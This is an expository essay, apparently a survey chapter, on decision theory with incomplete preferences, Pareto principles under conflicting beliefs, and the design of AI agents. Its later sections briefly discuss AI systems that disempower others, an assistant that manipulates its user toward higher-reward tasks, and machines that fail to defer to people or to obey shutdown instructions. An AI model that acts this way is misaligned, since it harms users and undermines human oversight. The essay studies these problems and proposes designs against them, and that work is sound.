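In the original game, rolls 1 and 2 involve only matchsticks, rolls 3 and 4 involve only marbles, and each pair averages to zero. By independence, Mira is indifferent between this game and keeping what she has. She prefers the improved game, which gives her more on rolls 2 and 4. In the improved game, rolls 1 and 4 average to a gain of four matchsticks and a loss of two marbles, so she can treat each of them as (4, −2). Rolls 2 and 3 average to a loss of two matchsticks and a gain of four marbles, so she can treat each of them as (−2, 4). These are the two trades in the Hard Game, so she should prefer the Hard Game to what she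 has.

Someone who wants to keep both incomplete preferences and Negative Dominance therefore has good reason to give up independence. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, develops a consistent theory that gives up independence but still respects stochastic dominance. Adopting such a theory would be a major change for a planner, because all the usual methods that compare policies by their expected utilities on a set of candidate utility functions, including the ones the committee used, satisfy independence.

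Francis and Gustafsson think Negative Dominance is the wrong principle to protect. They describe a job offer with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday. The alternative is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. Someone might be unable to rank the plain offer against either of the other packages, yet prefer it to the toss because it provides $10,000 and five days more than the toss does on average. This seems reasonable, and it also answers Lederman's complaint that Mira's preference for the Hard Game would be baseless, since the game gives her more on average of both things she cares about. However, this explanation won't satisfy someone who thinks that only the combinations she might take home can justify a preference.

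### Accepting complete rankings

Tarsney and colleagues present their result mainly as an argument that there are no gaps, so either one of Patricia's lives is better or the two are exactly equal. The argument doesn't depend on the more familiar charge that people with incomplete preferences can be exploited. They concede that it seems backwards to use principles about lotteries to settle whether an artist's life is better than a banker's. They also note that with infinite populations, fairly weak conditions rule out any complete ranking that has a finite description.

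If all outcomes can be ranked, they argue, most lotteries can be too. Suppose a coin toss decides between two outcomes. We can replace each outcome with an equally good one containing entirely different people, so that nobody could exist on both heads and tails. We then move everyone who would have existed on tails to heads, leaving tails empty. Each person's chance of each life is the same as before, so by Personal Good the new lottery is exactly as good as the old one. If we do this to two lotteries, both are empty on tails, and whichever has the better outcome on heads is better overall. Given transitivity and stochastic dominance, the argument works for any lottery with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities.

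This conclusion counts against treating every undominated policy as permissible, as Tarsney's earlier theory does. If policies can be completely ranked, some undominated policies are worse than other available ones. But the argument requires that the planner can swap one population for another, which a council with a fixed list of residents can't do. Even if a complete ranking exists, a planner who doesn't know it can still use dominance to exclude policies that are worse on every ranking that fits the evidence.

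### Giving up Negative Dominance

Rejecting Negative Dominance is the most natural choice for people who want to keep the gaps, in Tarsney and colleagues' view. It is especially natural for those who think that lives are unranked because it is indeterminate which complete ranking is correct. Suppose that $b$ is worth 1, that $a$ is worth somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and that $a^+$ is worth 0.1 more than $a$. The totals for the version in which Lottery 2 improves both artists' lives are:

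| Value of $a$ | Lottery 1, always | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails | Lottery 2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

In every row, some outcome of Lottery 2 has a higher total than Lottery 1, namely the one with two bankers if $a$ is worth little and the one with two artists if $a$ is worth a lot. Negative Dominance requires a single outcome that is better on every ranking, and there isn't one. Tarsney and colleagues suggest replacing it with the weaker principle that one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible complete ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. They conjecture that this principle is compatible with Personal Good if there are finitely many possible outcomes.

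A planner who adopts this solution can still exclude policies by person-by-person dominance, so Lottery 1 is not permissible if Lottery 2 is available. A planner who compares expected totals for every candidate value of $a$ also excludes Lottery 1, because Lottery 2's expected total is always 0.1 higher. Dominance of the total does not exclude Lottery 1, though, because if $a$ is worth 0.6, Lottery 1 guarantees a total of 1.6 and Lottery 2 may deliver only 1.4.

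The planner then has to accept that the choice may not produce a better result. If the coin lands tails and both people become bankers, that outcome is not better than either outcome Lottery 1 could have produced. The planner can defend the choice only by pointing to the chances each person had. Defenders of statewise maximality can't respond this way, because anyone who rejects Negative Dominance must also reject the stronger statewise principle.

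### Giving up Personal Good

The remaining option is to deny that better prospects for everyone make a policy better overall. Tarsney and colleagues mention that the philosopher Ralf Bader, who discovered the puzzle independently, would choose this option. One reason for it is that people get no benefit from how their lives might have turned out. If only actual lives matter, it is unclear why a better prospect counts as a benefit.

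Personal Good also fails badly when populations have no upper limit. Suppose a lottery adds people in stages, so that the final population may be 1, 3, 7, 15 or more, with each size two thirds as likely as the one before. The people added last have lives worth −1, and everyone else has a life worth 1. Those added last always outnumber the rest by one, so the total is −1. Yet anyone who exists has a two-thirds chance of a good life. Reversing all the signs makes the total 1 and reduces that chance to one third. By Personal Good, the first lottery is better, even though its total is certain to be worse. This counts against Personal Good as a universal law, but a planner with a fixed, finite list of stakeholders can't face such a lottery.

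Egalitarians who care about equality once outcomes are known have their own reasons to reject Personal Good, but those reasons may not apply here. Instead of improving Lottery 2, we can make Lottery 1 slightly worse for one person. Lottery 2 then gives both people $a$ or both people $b$, so Personal Good favours the lottery with perfectly equal outcomes. If equality makes these outcomes better than one artist and one banker, Negative Dominance no longer rules out preferring Lottery 2. If it doesn't, egalitarians still have no special reason to reject Personal Good's ranking.

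If a planner who permits every undominated policy gives up Personal Good, person-by-person dominance can no longer exclude Lottery 1. Both lotteries become permissible, although each person would choose the prospect that Lottery 2 gives them. The planner's answer also depends on how the two people's outcomes are correlated. If Lottery 1 gave both people $a$ on heads and both $b$ on tails, stochastic dominance would exclude it, because Lottery 2 would replace two artists with two better-off artists and leave the two bankers as they were. Each person's prospect is the same in both versions of Lottery 1, so neither has a self-interested reason to care which version the planner rejects.

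## One machine serving two owners with different beliefs

In the cases so far, stakeholders disagreed about what they wanted or how much each should count, but the planner used the same probabilities for everyone. Now suppose that two people commission a machine to act for both of them, and that they also disagree about the facts. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, work out what *ex ante* Pareto requires of the machine if each owner judges its policy by their own beliefs. (This Russell is the computer scientist Stuart Russell.)

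In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. The robot sees the cake before dividing it. It could always split the cake equally, or follow a colour bet, which gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green.

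| Policy | Alice's expected utility, by her beliefs | Bob's expected utility, by his beliefs | Each owner's expected utility if red and green are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always split | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Colour bet | 27 | 27 | 15 |

Both owners prefer the bet, because each is 90 per cent sure of winning.

### Why fixed weights fail

Suppose the robot maximises a weighted sum in which Alice's utility has weight $r$ and Bob's has weight $1-r$. Giving the whole cake to Alice scores $30r$, giving it to Bob scores $30(1-r)$, and splitting it scores 20. Alice can get the whole cake only if $r$ is at least 2/3, and Bob can get it only if $r$ is at most 1/3. No single weight allows both outcomes, even if the robot uses the colour to break ties, so at least one owner expects 20 or less whatever the weight.

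Averaging the owners' beliefs doesn't help. The average gives each colour a 50 per cent chance, but this no longer matters once the robot has seen the cake, so with equal weights the robot splits it. If the robot had to commit to a policy beforehand, it would still split the cake, because the bet is worth only 15 to each owner under the averaged belief. Maximising a fixed weighted sum under the averaged belief therefore leaves both owners expecting 20 when both could expect 27.

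### How the weights shift

Let $P_j(o)$ be the probability that owner $j$ gives to observation $o$. Let $E_j[U_j \mid o, a]$ be that owner's expected utility, by their own beliefs, if the machine observes $o$ and then takes action $a$. The machine can randomise between policies, so every Pareto-efficient policy maximises

$$w_1E_1[U_1] + w_2E_2[U_2]$$

for some non-negative weights. Conversely, any policy that maximises this sum with two positive weights is Pareto efficient. If the machine makes one observation and then takes one action, $a_o$, the sum is

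$$\sum_o \Big(w_1P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1\mid o,a_o] + w_2P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2\mid o,a_o]\Big).$$

The action after each colour of cake affects only that colour's term, so the machine can maximise each term separately. After observing $o$, it gives the owners weights of $w_1P_1(o)$ and $w_2P_2(o)$.

With equal starting weights, a red cake changes the weights to 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 13.5, splitting it scores 10 and giving it to Bob scores 1.5. A green cake reverses the weights, so the resulting policy is the colour bet. Any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 leads to the same policy. If each owner were only 60 per cent sure of their colour, the bet would be worth just 18 to each of them. Equal starting weights would shift only to a ratio of three to two, and the robot would split the cake.

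Critch and Russell prove the general result for any number of steps. Let $h_i$ be the history of observations and actions up to step $i$. The machine chooses its next action, or a lottery $\alpha$ over actions, to maximise

$$\sum_{j=1,2} w_j\,P_j\big(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i})\big)\,E_j[U_j\mid h_i;\alpha].$$

The middle factor is the probability that owner $j$'s original beliefs assign to everything the machine has observed. The "do" means this probability takes the machine's past actions as fixed, so owners get no credit for predicting what the machine itself would do. We calculate the expected utility assuming the machine follows the same rule at every later step, so we must solve the problem backwards from the last step. If the owners share the same beliefs, the middle factors are equal and drop out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

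Because the factors multiply, small disagreements can have large effects over time. Suppose Alice gives a 60 per cent chance to each of ten independent events, Bob gives each a 40 per cent chance, and they all happen. The ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's grows by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so equal starting weights become 98 per cent for Alice and 2 per cent for Bob. An owner who gave zero probability to an event that then happens loses all influence permanently.

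Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple machine of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and offered another way to understand the weights. An imaginary hidden coin, flipped at the start, decides whose outlook is correct. An outlook includes both beliefs about the world and a utility function. The weights are the machine's probabilities for how the coin landed, and it updates them by Bayes's rule. Critch compares this to the feeling that we can discover what is right by observing the world, but concedes that the coin is a fiction that mixes facts with values.

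### What the owners have to accept

The bet lowers the owners' total utility from 40 to 30 whatever colour the cake is. With shared probabilities and finite expectations, *ex ante* Pareto and dominance in total utility can't rank two policies in opposite directions. Here they do, because Alice and Bob calculate their expected utilities with different probabilities.

The machine's ranking of policies also violates Negative Dominance, the principle from the previous section, even though the machine can rank every pair of outcomes. With equal starting weights, always splitting the cake scores 20, and always giving it to Alice or always giving it to Bob scores 15. Yet the colour bet, which always gives the whole cake to one of them, scores 27. This happens because Alice's utility counts nine times as much if the cake is red as if it is green.

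The result assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice thought Bob had seen the cake, she would do better to change her mind than to bet. Critch suggests that she might even trade some of her weight for Bob's information.

Owners may also have reason to misreport their beliefs, as Critch warns and the cake example confirms. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice says that both colours are equally likely. If the cake is red, her weight is still high enough for the robot to give her all of it, but if it is green, the weights are 0.25 for her and 0.45 for Bob, so the robot splits it. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 29 instead of 27. Bob, who reported honestly, expects 18, which is less than he would get if the robot always split the cake.

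The owners also have to bargain over the starting weights, because Pareto efficiency doesn't determine them. Critch and Russell add that both must be willing to keep to the agreement after the machine settles the bet and one of them loses.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

If two owners have different beliefs, the fact that both prefer a policy may not be a good reason for a designer to choose it. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and being killed at −5. Each prefers to fight because he is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win (anything above 5/6 would be enough). But their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least one of them is badly wrong. If each had a 50 per cent chance, each would have an expected utility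 of −2. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler conclude only that the men's agreement does not justify the duel, not that society should stop it.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious. In his example, the people of a poor country all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect it to end their traditional way of life, which they would welcome. Others expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life intact, which is what they want. Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

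The argument assumes that a preference alone is not a reason. A planner who relies only on what the people themselves think must therefore look at their reasons, which conflict here. The planner has no basis for choosing between those reasons and so doesn't have to follow the people's agreement, but the conflict is no reason to reject the bridge either. The cake bet has the same structure, since Alice likes it because she expects a red cake and wants all of it, while Bob expects a green cake and wants all of that.

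People can also agree on a procedure for opposite reasons, as the machine's owners do. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of a proposal each believe that more than two thirds of voters are on their side. They all vote to adopt a two-thirds rule because each side expects to win under it.

However, nobody minds when people trade because they have different tastes. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) compare two mathematically identical trades. In one, a person who likes apples twice as much as bananas trades with someone who has the opposite taste. In the other, a person who gives a 2/3 chance to an oil price above $100 bets against someone who gives it a 1/3 chance. They argue that the trades differ because tastes can't be wrong, whereas the two probabilities can't both be right. This argument requires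 more than a purely personal view of probability. It also doesn't show who is wrong, since one red cake doesn't prove that Bob was unreasonable to give it a 10 per cent chance.

### Restricted Pareto principles

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply the Pareto principle only to options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the planner must be too. They assume that the planner maximises expected utility with one utility function and one probability distribution. They prove that the restricted principle holds exactly when the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of people's utility functions (plus a constant) and the planner's probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities. Excluding negative weights requires further conditions.

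Agreement about options constrains the planner's beliefs. If everyone gives an event a 50 per cent chance, they are all indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The planner must be indifferent too, and so must also give the event a 50 per cent chance. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler extend this reasoning to show that the planner's probability for any event is a weighted sum of everyone's probabilities for it.

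A planner of this kind can't shift the owners' weights. With equal weights, the planner would have the robot split the cake, although both owners prefer the bet. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had already noticed that every expert on a panel may prefer one option while their average utilities and probabilities favour another. He thought the averages were the better guide.

But averages can go wrong even when people agree about the probabilities. Mongin describes an urn in which a few of the balls, say 10 per cent, are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. A planner asks each for the chance that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Someone who drew a white ball says 10 per cent, because the number is even only if the other person drew one too. If both say 10 per cent, both drew white balls and the number is certainly even, yet the average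 of their answers is 10 per cent. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a similar objection to the restricted Pareto principle, which may require the planner to follow a shared preference that everyone would drop after pooling their private information. Critch and Russell's assumption that the owners know each other's beliefs excludes the urn case, because once the two people hear each other's answers they both realise that the number is even.

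Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler propose no-betting Pareto, under which one policy dominates another if everyone affected prefers it by their own beliefs and some single belief would also make them all prefer it. This doesn't require averaging their beliefs. Alice would prefer the cake bet only if she thought red more than 2/3 likely, and Bob only if he thought it less than 1/3 likely, so no single belief would make both prefer it. The duel fails the test for the same reason.

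Many trades between people who disagree still pass. In one of their examples, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90 per cent chance of success and Barry thinks it has a 30 per cent chance. Barry puts up $1 million in return for half of a possible $10 million profit. The deal would be justified for both if they shared any estimate of the chance of success above 1/6.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler also prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people affected, the new policy gives a higher weighted sum in at least one state of the world. So if a policy maximises a weighted sum with fixed positive weights in every state, no other policy can dominate it in their sense. Splitting the cake is such a policy, so the bet doesn't dominate it. Splitting doesn't dominate the bet either, because neither owner prefers splitting. Both policies are therefore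 permissible. No-betting Pareto forbids the shifting weights only if the designer requires every departure from an equal split to pass the test.

Adding unlikely states makes the test easy to pass. Suppose the bet also gives each owner a whole cake if the cake is blue, which both think impossible. A shared belief that gives blue more than a 1/3 chance, and divides the rest equally between red and green, would justify the bet. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler acknowledge that the test depends on a careful choice of states. They still prefer not to limit the shared belief to mixtures of people's actual beliefs, because if some people are wrong, all of them may be wrong.

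Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, do use only those mixtures, and their criterion can reject a bet outright. In a story they tell, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson bet $100 on whether a pillow had a natural filling. Each was 90 per cent sure of being right. They had to cut the pillow open to settle the bet, and the winner had to pay $50 to replace it. Each therefore expected to gain $35, although the bet was certain to destroy a good pillow. A policy is belief-neutral inefficient if, under every mixture of people's beliefs, some alternative is a Pareto improvement, though the alternative may differ between mixtures.

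The cake bet is inefficient in this sense. If both owners gave red a 90 per cent chance, the bet would be worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. A lottery with an 80 per cent chance of giving Alice the whole cake and a 20 per cent chance of splitting it would be worth 28 to Alice and 4 to Bob. Similar lotteries are better for both owners than the bet under every other mixture of their beliefs. But if half a cake were worth exactly half as much as a whole one, the bet would be efficient and the criterion would allow it. The criterion also assumes that the planner knows someone's beliefs are distorted, but two reasonable owners may not have distorted beliefs.

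| Principle | Verdict on the cake bet and the equal split |
|---|---|
| *Ex ante* Pareto, using each owner's beliefs | The bet is better |
| Restricted Pareto with one averaged belief and equal weights | The split is better |
| No-betting Pareto | Neither dominates the other |
| Belief-neutral efficiency | The bet is inefficient |

Beliefs can cause trouble even if both owners are undecided in the same way. Suppose both think that the chance of red is somewhere between 20 and 80 per cent. A new policy gives Alice a gain of 3 if the cake is red and a loss of 1 if it is green, and does the reverse for Bob. Alice can't call the policy an improvement, because she would lose on average if the chance of red were 20 per cent. Bob can't either, because he would lose on average if it were 80 per cent. Yet their combined payoff rises by 2 whatever the colour. Under Kurata and Nakamura's Pareto* principle,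 from the section on committees, the planner could not judge the new policy at least as good as the old one. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), they trace this kind of problem to spurious unanimity and avoid it by applying Pareto* only where people have the same tastes.

### When one person's beliefs are enough

Nakamura examines whether a planner could respect everyone's preferences by staying undecided about the probabilities. Each person, and the planner, has a utility function $u$ and a function $c(p)$ that measures how implausible they find each probability distribution $p$. The most plausible distributions have $c(p) = 0$. Someone finds policy $f$ at least as good as policy $g$ if, for every $p$,

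$$E_p[u(f)] + c(p) \ge E_p[u(g)].$$

An implausible distribution therefore counts against $f$ only if $f$ does much worse than $g$ under it.

Nakamura assumes that for each person there are two outcomes that matter only to that person, and that the ordinary Pareto principle holds. The planner's utility function must then be a weighted sum of people's utility functions, with non-negative weights $\alpha_i$, and the planner's function $c_0$ must satisfy $c_0(p) \ge \alpha_i c_i(p)$ for every person and every $p$. The planner must find some distribution $p$ most plausible, which means $c_0(p) = 0$, so everyone with a positive weight must also find $p$ most plausible. If Alice's most plausible chance of red is 51 per cent and Bob's is 50 per cent, one of them must get a weight of zero, however plausible each finds the other's figure.

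Critch and Russell's machine respects both owners because it gives Alice's utility more weight if the cake is red. Nakamura's model rules this out, since its planner values an outcome the same way in every state.

Nakamura proves that the impossibility remains under Dominance Pareto, a condition that seems to ignore agreements that depend on conflicting beliefs. Under this condition, if one person finds $f$ at least as good as $g$, and everyone else finds $f$'s outcome at least as good as $g$'s in every state, then $f$ is at least as good as $g$ overall. Only one person's beliefs matter in such a comparison, but the condition still implies the same restrictions on the planner as the theorem above, so the planner must ignore one of the owners.

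The cake example shows how the conflict returns. Each owner starts with half a cake. The first step gives Alice a whole cake if it is red and nothing if it is green, and leaves Bob's half alone. Alice prefers this, and Bob is indifferent. The second step gives Bob a whole cake if it is green and nothing if it is red. Bob prefers this, and Alice is indifferent. By Dominance Pareto, each step leads to a policy at least as good as the one before, and together the steps turn the equal split into the colour bet. A planner with transitive preferences must therefore rank the bet at least as high as the split, although Dominance Pareto does not compare them directly.

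### Beliefs, tastes or both

A designer who respects only the owners' tastes can still have the machine learn from their beliefs. Suppose the machine starts with the average of the two owners' probabilities and updates it by Bayes's rule. If the cake turns out to be red, its forecasts then rely on Alice's beliefs nine times as much as on Bob's. Critch and Russell's rule produces the same ratio, but it also gives Alice's interests nine times as much weight as Bob's. The designer has to decide whether an owner who predicts well should only have more influence over the machine's forecasts or should also receive more of the benefits.

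The case for honouring both beliefs and tastes is strongest when the owners are free to walk away. Critch and Russell worry that two countries that can't agree on a shared AI system will race to build separate ones, and an agreement worth 27 to each side is easier to reach than one worth 20. The case is weaker when the owners act for other people. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler would be troubled if two retirement funds made a trade that no shared belief could justify, because the employees could lose their savings. Fixed weights and a pooled belief seem the better default for a public body, or for a machine whose users never agreed to bet their share of its services.

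Ignoring an owner's beliefs is harder to defend if nobody else is affected. Suppose the machine packs a bag for each owner, and an umbrella is worth carrying only if the chance of rain is above 70 per cent. Alice thinks the chance is 90 per cent and Bob thinks it is 10 per cent. If the machine uses a single belief for both, it will pack at least one bag against its owner's wishes. The designer could instead use each owner's beliefs for that owner's own affairs and a pooled belief for shared goods such as the cake. The machine could not then rank every policy transitively, because the two steps above lead from the split to a bet that it considers worse than the split. But the policy between those steps needs one and a half cakes if the cake is red, so a machine with only one cake would never have to choose it.

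## AI agents without a complete ranking of outcomes

The machine that served two owners could rank every pair of actions because it had a weight for each owner at every step. Some researchers think an AI system should instead leave some outcomes unranked, as Patricia does with her two careers. Eckersley made an early case for this in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), focusing on high-stakes systems such as those that help allocate medical care.

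### Conflicting principles as evidence of uncertainty

Eckersley's argument starts from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems in which plausible principles lead in a circle. One of the simplest begins with a suitably chosen population H of very happy people:

1. Make everyone in H slightly happier and add a great many people whose lives are barely worth living. The result, M, is at least as good as H, because the original people gain and the newcomers' lives are worth living.
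2. Replace M with an equally large population E, in which everyone has the same life, slightly better than the newcomers' lives in M. E is at least as good as M because it is equal.
3. Make everyone in E slightly happier. The result, F, is better than E.
4. Lives in F are still barely worth living, so H is at least as good as F.

The first three steps make F better than H, which contradicts the fourth. No complete and transitive ranking satisfies all four principles.

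Eckersley's solution is to leave some of these pairs unranked. If a system accepts the first three steps, it can't leave only H and F unranked, because those steps make F better than H by transitivity. The same is true of any other single pair, since the remaining steps form a chain between its two members. The system must therefore leave at least two of the principles uncertain, and in this circle two are enough. If H is unranked against both M and F, the remaining steps run from M through E to F and don't connect to H.

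The alternative is a probability distribution over complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the $n$ principles in a circle, so the probabilities of violating each one add up to at least 1. At least one principle therefore has a probability of $1/n$ or more of being wrong, which is 25 per cent here. Eckersley also derives limits on the probabilities that a system can give to comparisons between pairs of outcomes if they are to represent uncertainty about a ranking. If it gives a probability of 90 per cent to X being better than Y and 90 per cent to Y being better than Z, it must give at least 80 per cent to X being better than Z.

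A designer could avoid all this by rejecting one principle outright, but Eckersley thought that would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about which one to reject. Eckersley also conjectured that powerful agents with open-ended goals they are certain of will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents uncertain of their goals will do so only to those who threaten a wide range of goals.

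### When a machine should defer

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study the question with an assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences but must learn them from the person's choices. The machine can take a new action $x$, keep the status quo $o$, or defer and let the person choose between them.

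Suppose the status quo is worth 0. The table compares a machine that thinks $x$ is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 with one that knows it is worth 10:

| | Act at once | Do nothing | Defer to someone who never errs | Defer to someone who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain machine | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Certain machine | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

Benavoli and colleagues prove in general that, when a person has one utility function and never errs, an uncertain machine always does best by deferring to them. If the person sometimes errs, deferring is never best for a machine that is certain. For an uncertain machine, it depends on how uncertain the machine is and how fallible the person is. In their simulation of 1,000 people, each of whom gave the machine 30 noisy comparisons, a machine that kept only its best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred.

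People with incomplete preferences, represented by several utility functions, can look fallible when they aren't. Suppose $x$ scores 4 higher than $y$ on one of a person's two utility functions and 3 lower on the other. If forced to choose, the person may give the first function a weight that varies between choices, say with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. They will then pick $x$ about 76 per cent of the time. A machine that assumes a single utility function will treat the reversals as errors, and if it is also certain of its estimate, it will never defer to the person. Benavoli and colleagues see this flaw in the usual data for training language models, where annotators have to pick the better of two answers.

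They would let people report being unable to rank two options, and give the machine a list of utilities for each action. The machine then chooses by maximality, so it rules out an action only if another is Pareto better across these utilities. (They also consider a version that corresponds to E-admissibility.) When the machine defers to a person, that person accepts $x$ only if it dominates the status quo. Their main proposition here is that no action dominates deferring to a person who never errs, whether or not the machine is uncertain. If the person errs and the machine is certain, some other action always dominates deferring.

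Benavoli and colleagues explain that these results hold when one option is better than the other, and that otherwise the machine stays undecided. Allowing for incomplete preferences does not guarantee that a machine will defer. Suppose that, compared with the status quo, $x$ is equally likely to change the two utilities by (4, −1) or by (−1, 4). The person would refuse $x$ in either case, so deferring yields (0, 0), while acting at once yields (1.5, 1.5) on average. If the machine compares expected utilities, acting dominates deferring, even when the person never makes a mistake. This is the same conflict with Negative Dominance as in the case of Mira, who would refuse each trade but may want the coin toss between them.

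For instructions to shut down, the same paper proposes a strict order of priority instead of a gap. Enough unfinished tasks could outweigh a finite bonus for obeying, so the machine compares actions by obedience first and uses everything else only to break ties. This ranking is complete, but it violates the continuity axiom, so no single ordinary utility function can represent it. Strict priority suits a clear instruction better than a rule such as "do not kill". Given strict priority, that rule would forbid driving, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident.

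### Recognising a hard choice

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls a choice hard if its options are unranked, and argues that current AI agents can't recognise such choices. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of its objectives always finds a winner or a tie. Computing the Pareto front doesn't help, because some choices between options on the front are easy. For example, preventing an atrocity and eating a slice of cake are both on the front if enjoying cake is one of the objectives. Two baskets of fruit that a shopper finds exactly equal are also both on the front.

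Wang suggests giving the agent several reward models with slightly different weights, and treating a choice as hard when the models rank the options differently. Suppose the agent is choosing between Lisbon, which scores 6 for cost and 2 for architecture, and Barcelona, which scores 2 and 6. One model gives cost a weight of 0.4 and architecture 0.6, and the other reverses these weights. The first model scores Barcelona higher, by 4.4 to 3.6, and the second scores Lisbon higher by the same margin. Raising Lisbon's cost score to 6.5 would break a tie, but here the models still rank the cities differently. If the score rises to 9, both models rank Lisbon first.

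This is the committee's maximality rule used by an AI agent, so Wang's criticism applies only to agents that optimise with one set of weights. The designer still has to choose the range of weights, and a narrower range leaves the agent with fewer hard choices. Wang has not tested the idea.

Collecting suitable data may be harder. Someone who picks Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference while deciding. Benavoli and colleagues would let people report that they can't rank two options, but Wang doubts that most people can tell this inability apart from indifference or uncertainty. Patterns in people's choices might help, because in Benavoli and colleagues' model people reverse their choices most often when their utility functions conflict sharply, whereas ordinary noise doesn't depend on such conflicts.

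Wang mostly sets language models aside, arguing that a model that recommends a city for a holiday is predicting text and has no stake in the trip. This argument is less convincing for models that carry out long tasks on their own. But Wang adds that even studies that treat language models as decision-makers have not shown that the models distinguish hard choices from ties.

### Expected utility as a standard for machines

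Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, so leaving gaps in an agent's ranking of outcomes does not necessarily make it a worse agent. They note that many decision theorists don't regard completeness as a requirement of rationality, and ask only that the agent's preferences could be extended to a coherent complete ranking. They also cite work showing that many utility functions are too hard to maximise exactly in any reasonable time, so an agent with limited computing power may do better by not trying to. Expected utility theory predicts little by itself, because even a machine that does nothing maximises some utility function, such as one that rewards doing nothing.

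Their deeper complaint is that expected utility takes preferences as given, so it gives a designer no way to decide which preferences are acceptable or how much to value an animal's life. They would have everyone with a stake in a system negotiate standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant, and then align the system with those standards. Wang replies that such standards can themselves produce hard choices. This seems right, since a good assistant to a council must still weigh the farms against the shops.

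Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe a design that leaves some outcomes unranked for safety. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points a day for writing code and 2 for proofreading, and maximises its total. It then has a reason to persuade its user to ask for code. Under their design, the assistant would rank two histories only if the user assigned the same tasks at the same times in both. It would still try to do each task well, but it would have no preference about which task it got. They concede that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale. Leaving histories unranked also doesn't rule out manipulation, because an assistant with no preference between two schedules may still pick the one it reaches by manipulating the user.

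### Losing out one permissible step at a time

The best-known objection to incomplete preferences is that an agent can lose something it values through a series of individually permissible choices. Suppose a machine manages a town's flood defences, and every way of weighting the farms against the shops is admissible. Plan $A^+$ is worth 7 to the farms and 3 to the shops, $A$ is worth 6 and 2, and $B$ is worth 3 and 7.

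| Offer | Current plan | Alternative | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $A^+$ (7, 3) | $B$ (3, 7) | Unranked |
| Second | $B$ (3, 7) | $A$ (6, 2) | Unranked |

The machine may accept both offers, but it then ends up with $A$, which is worse than $A^+$ for both stakeholders. A contractor who keeps the difference each time gets free money from the machine, so philosophers call the argument a money pump. Ruth Chang suggested this one, and Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) develops money pumps for all the axioms of expected utility. The arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so much depends on whether this one succeeds.

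Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that the machine's preferences permit the second swap but don't require it. The machine can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, once it has turned down $A^+$, it must refuse $A$ and keep $B$.

Thornley shows that the rule never makes the machine act against its preferences if the machine's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. In this example, the rule could do so only if the machine preferred the forbidden $A$ to $B$. But $A$ is worse than $A^+$, so $B$ would be worse than $A^+$ too. Both results of accepting the first offer would then be worse than $A^+$, and the machine would have refused that offer.

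Applying dominance to whole policies gives the same answer. The machine has three policies: keep $A^+$, swap once and end with $B$, or swap twice and end with $A$. The first dominates the third, so only the first two are permissible. The machine would miss this if it considered one offer at a time, because $A^+$ is no longer available when the second offer arrives.

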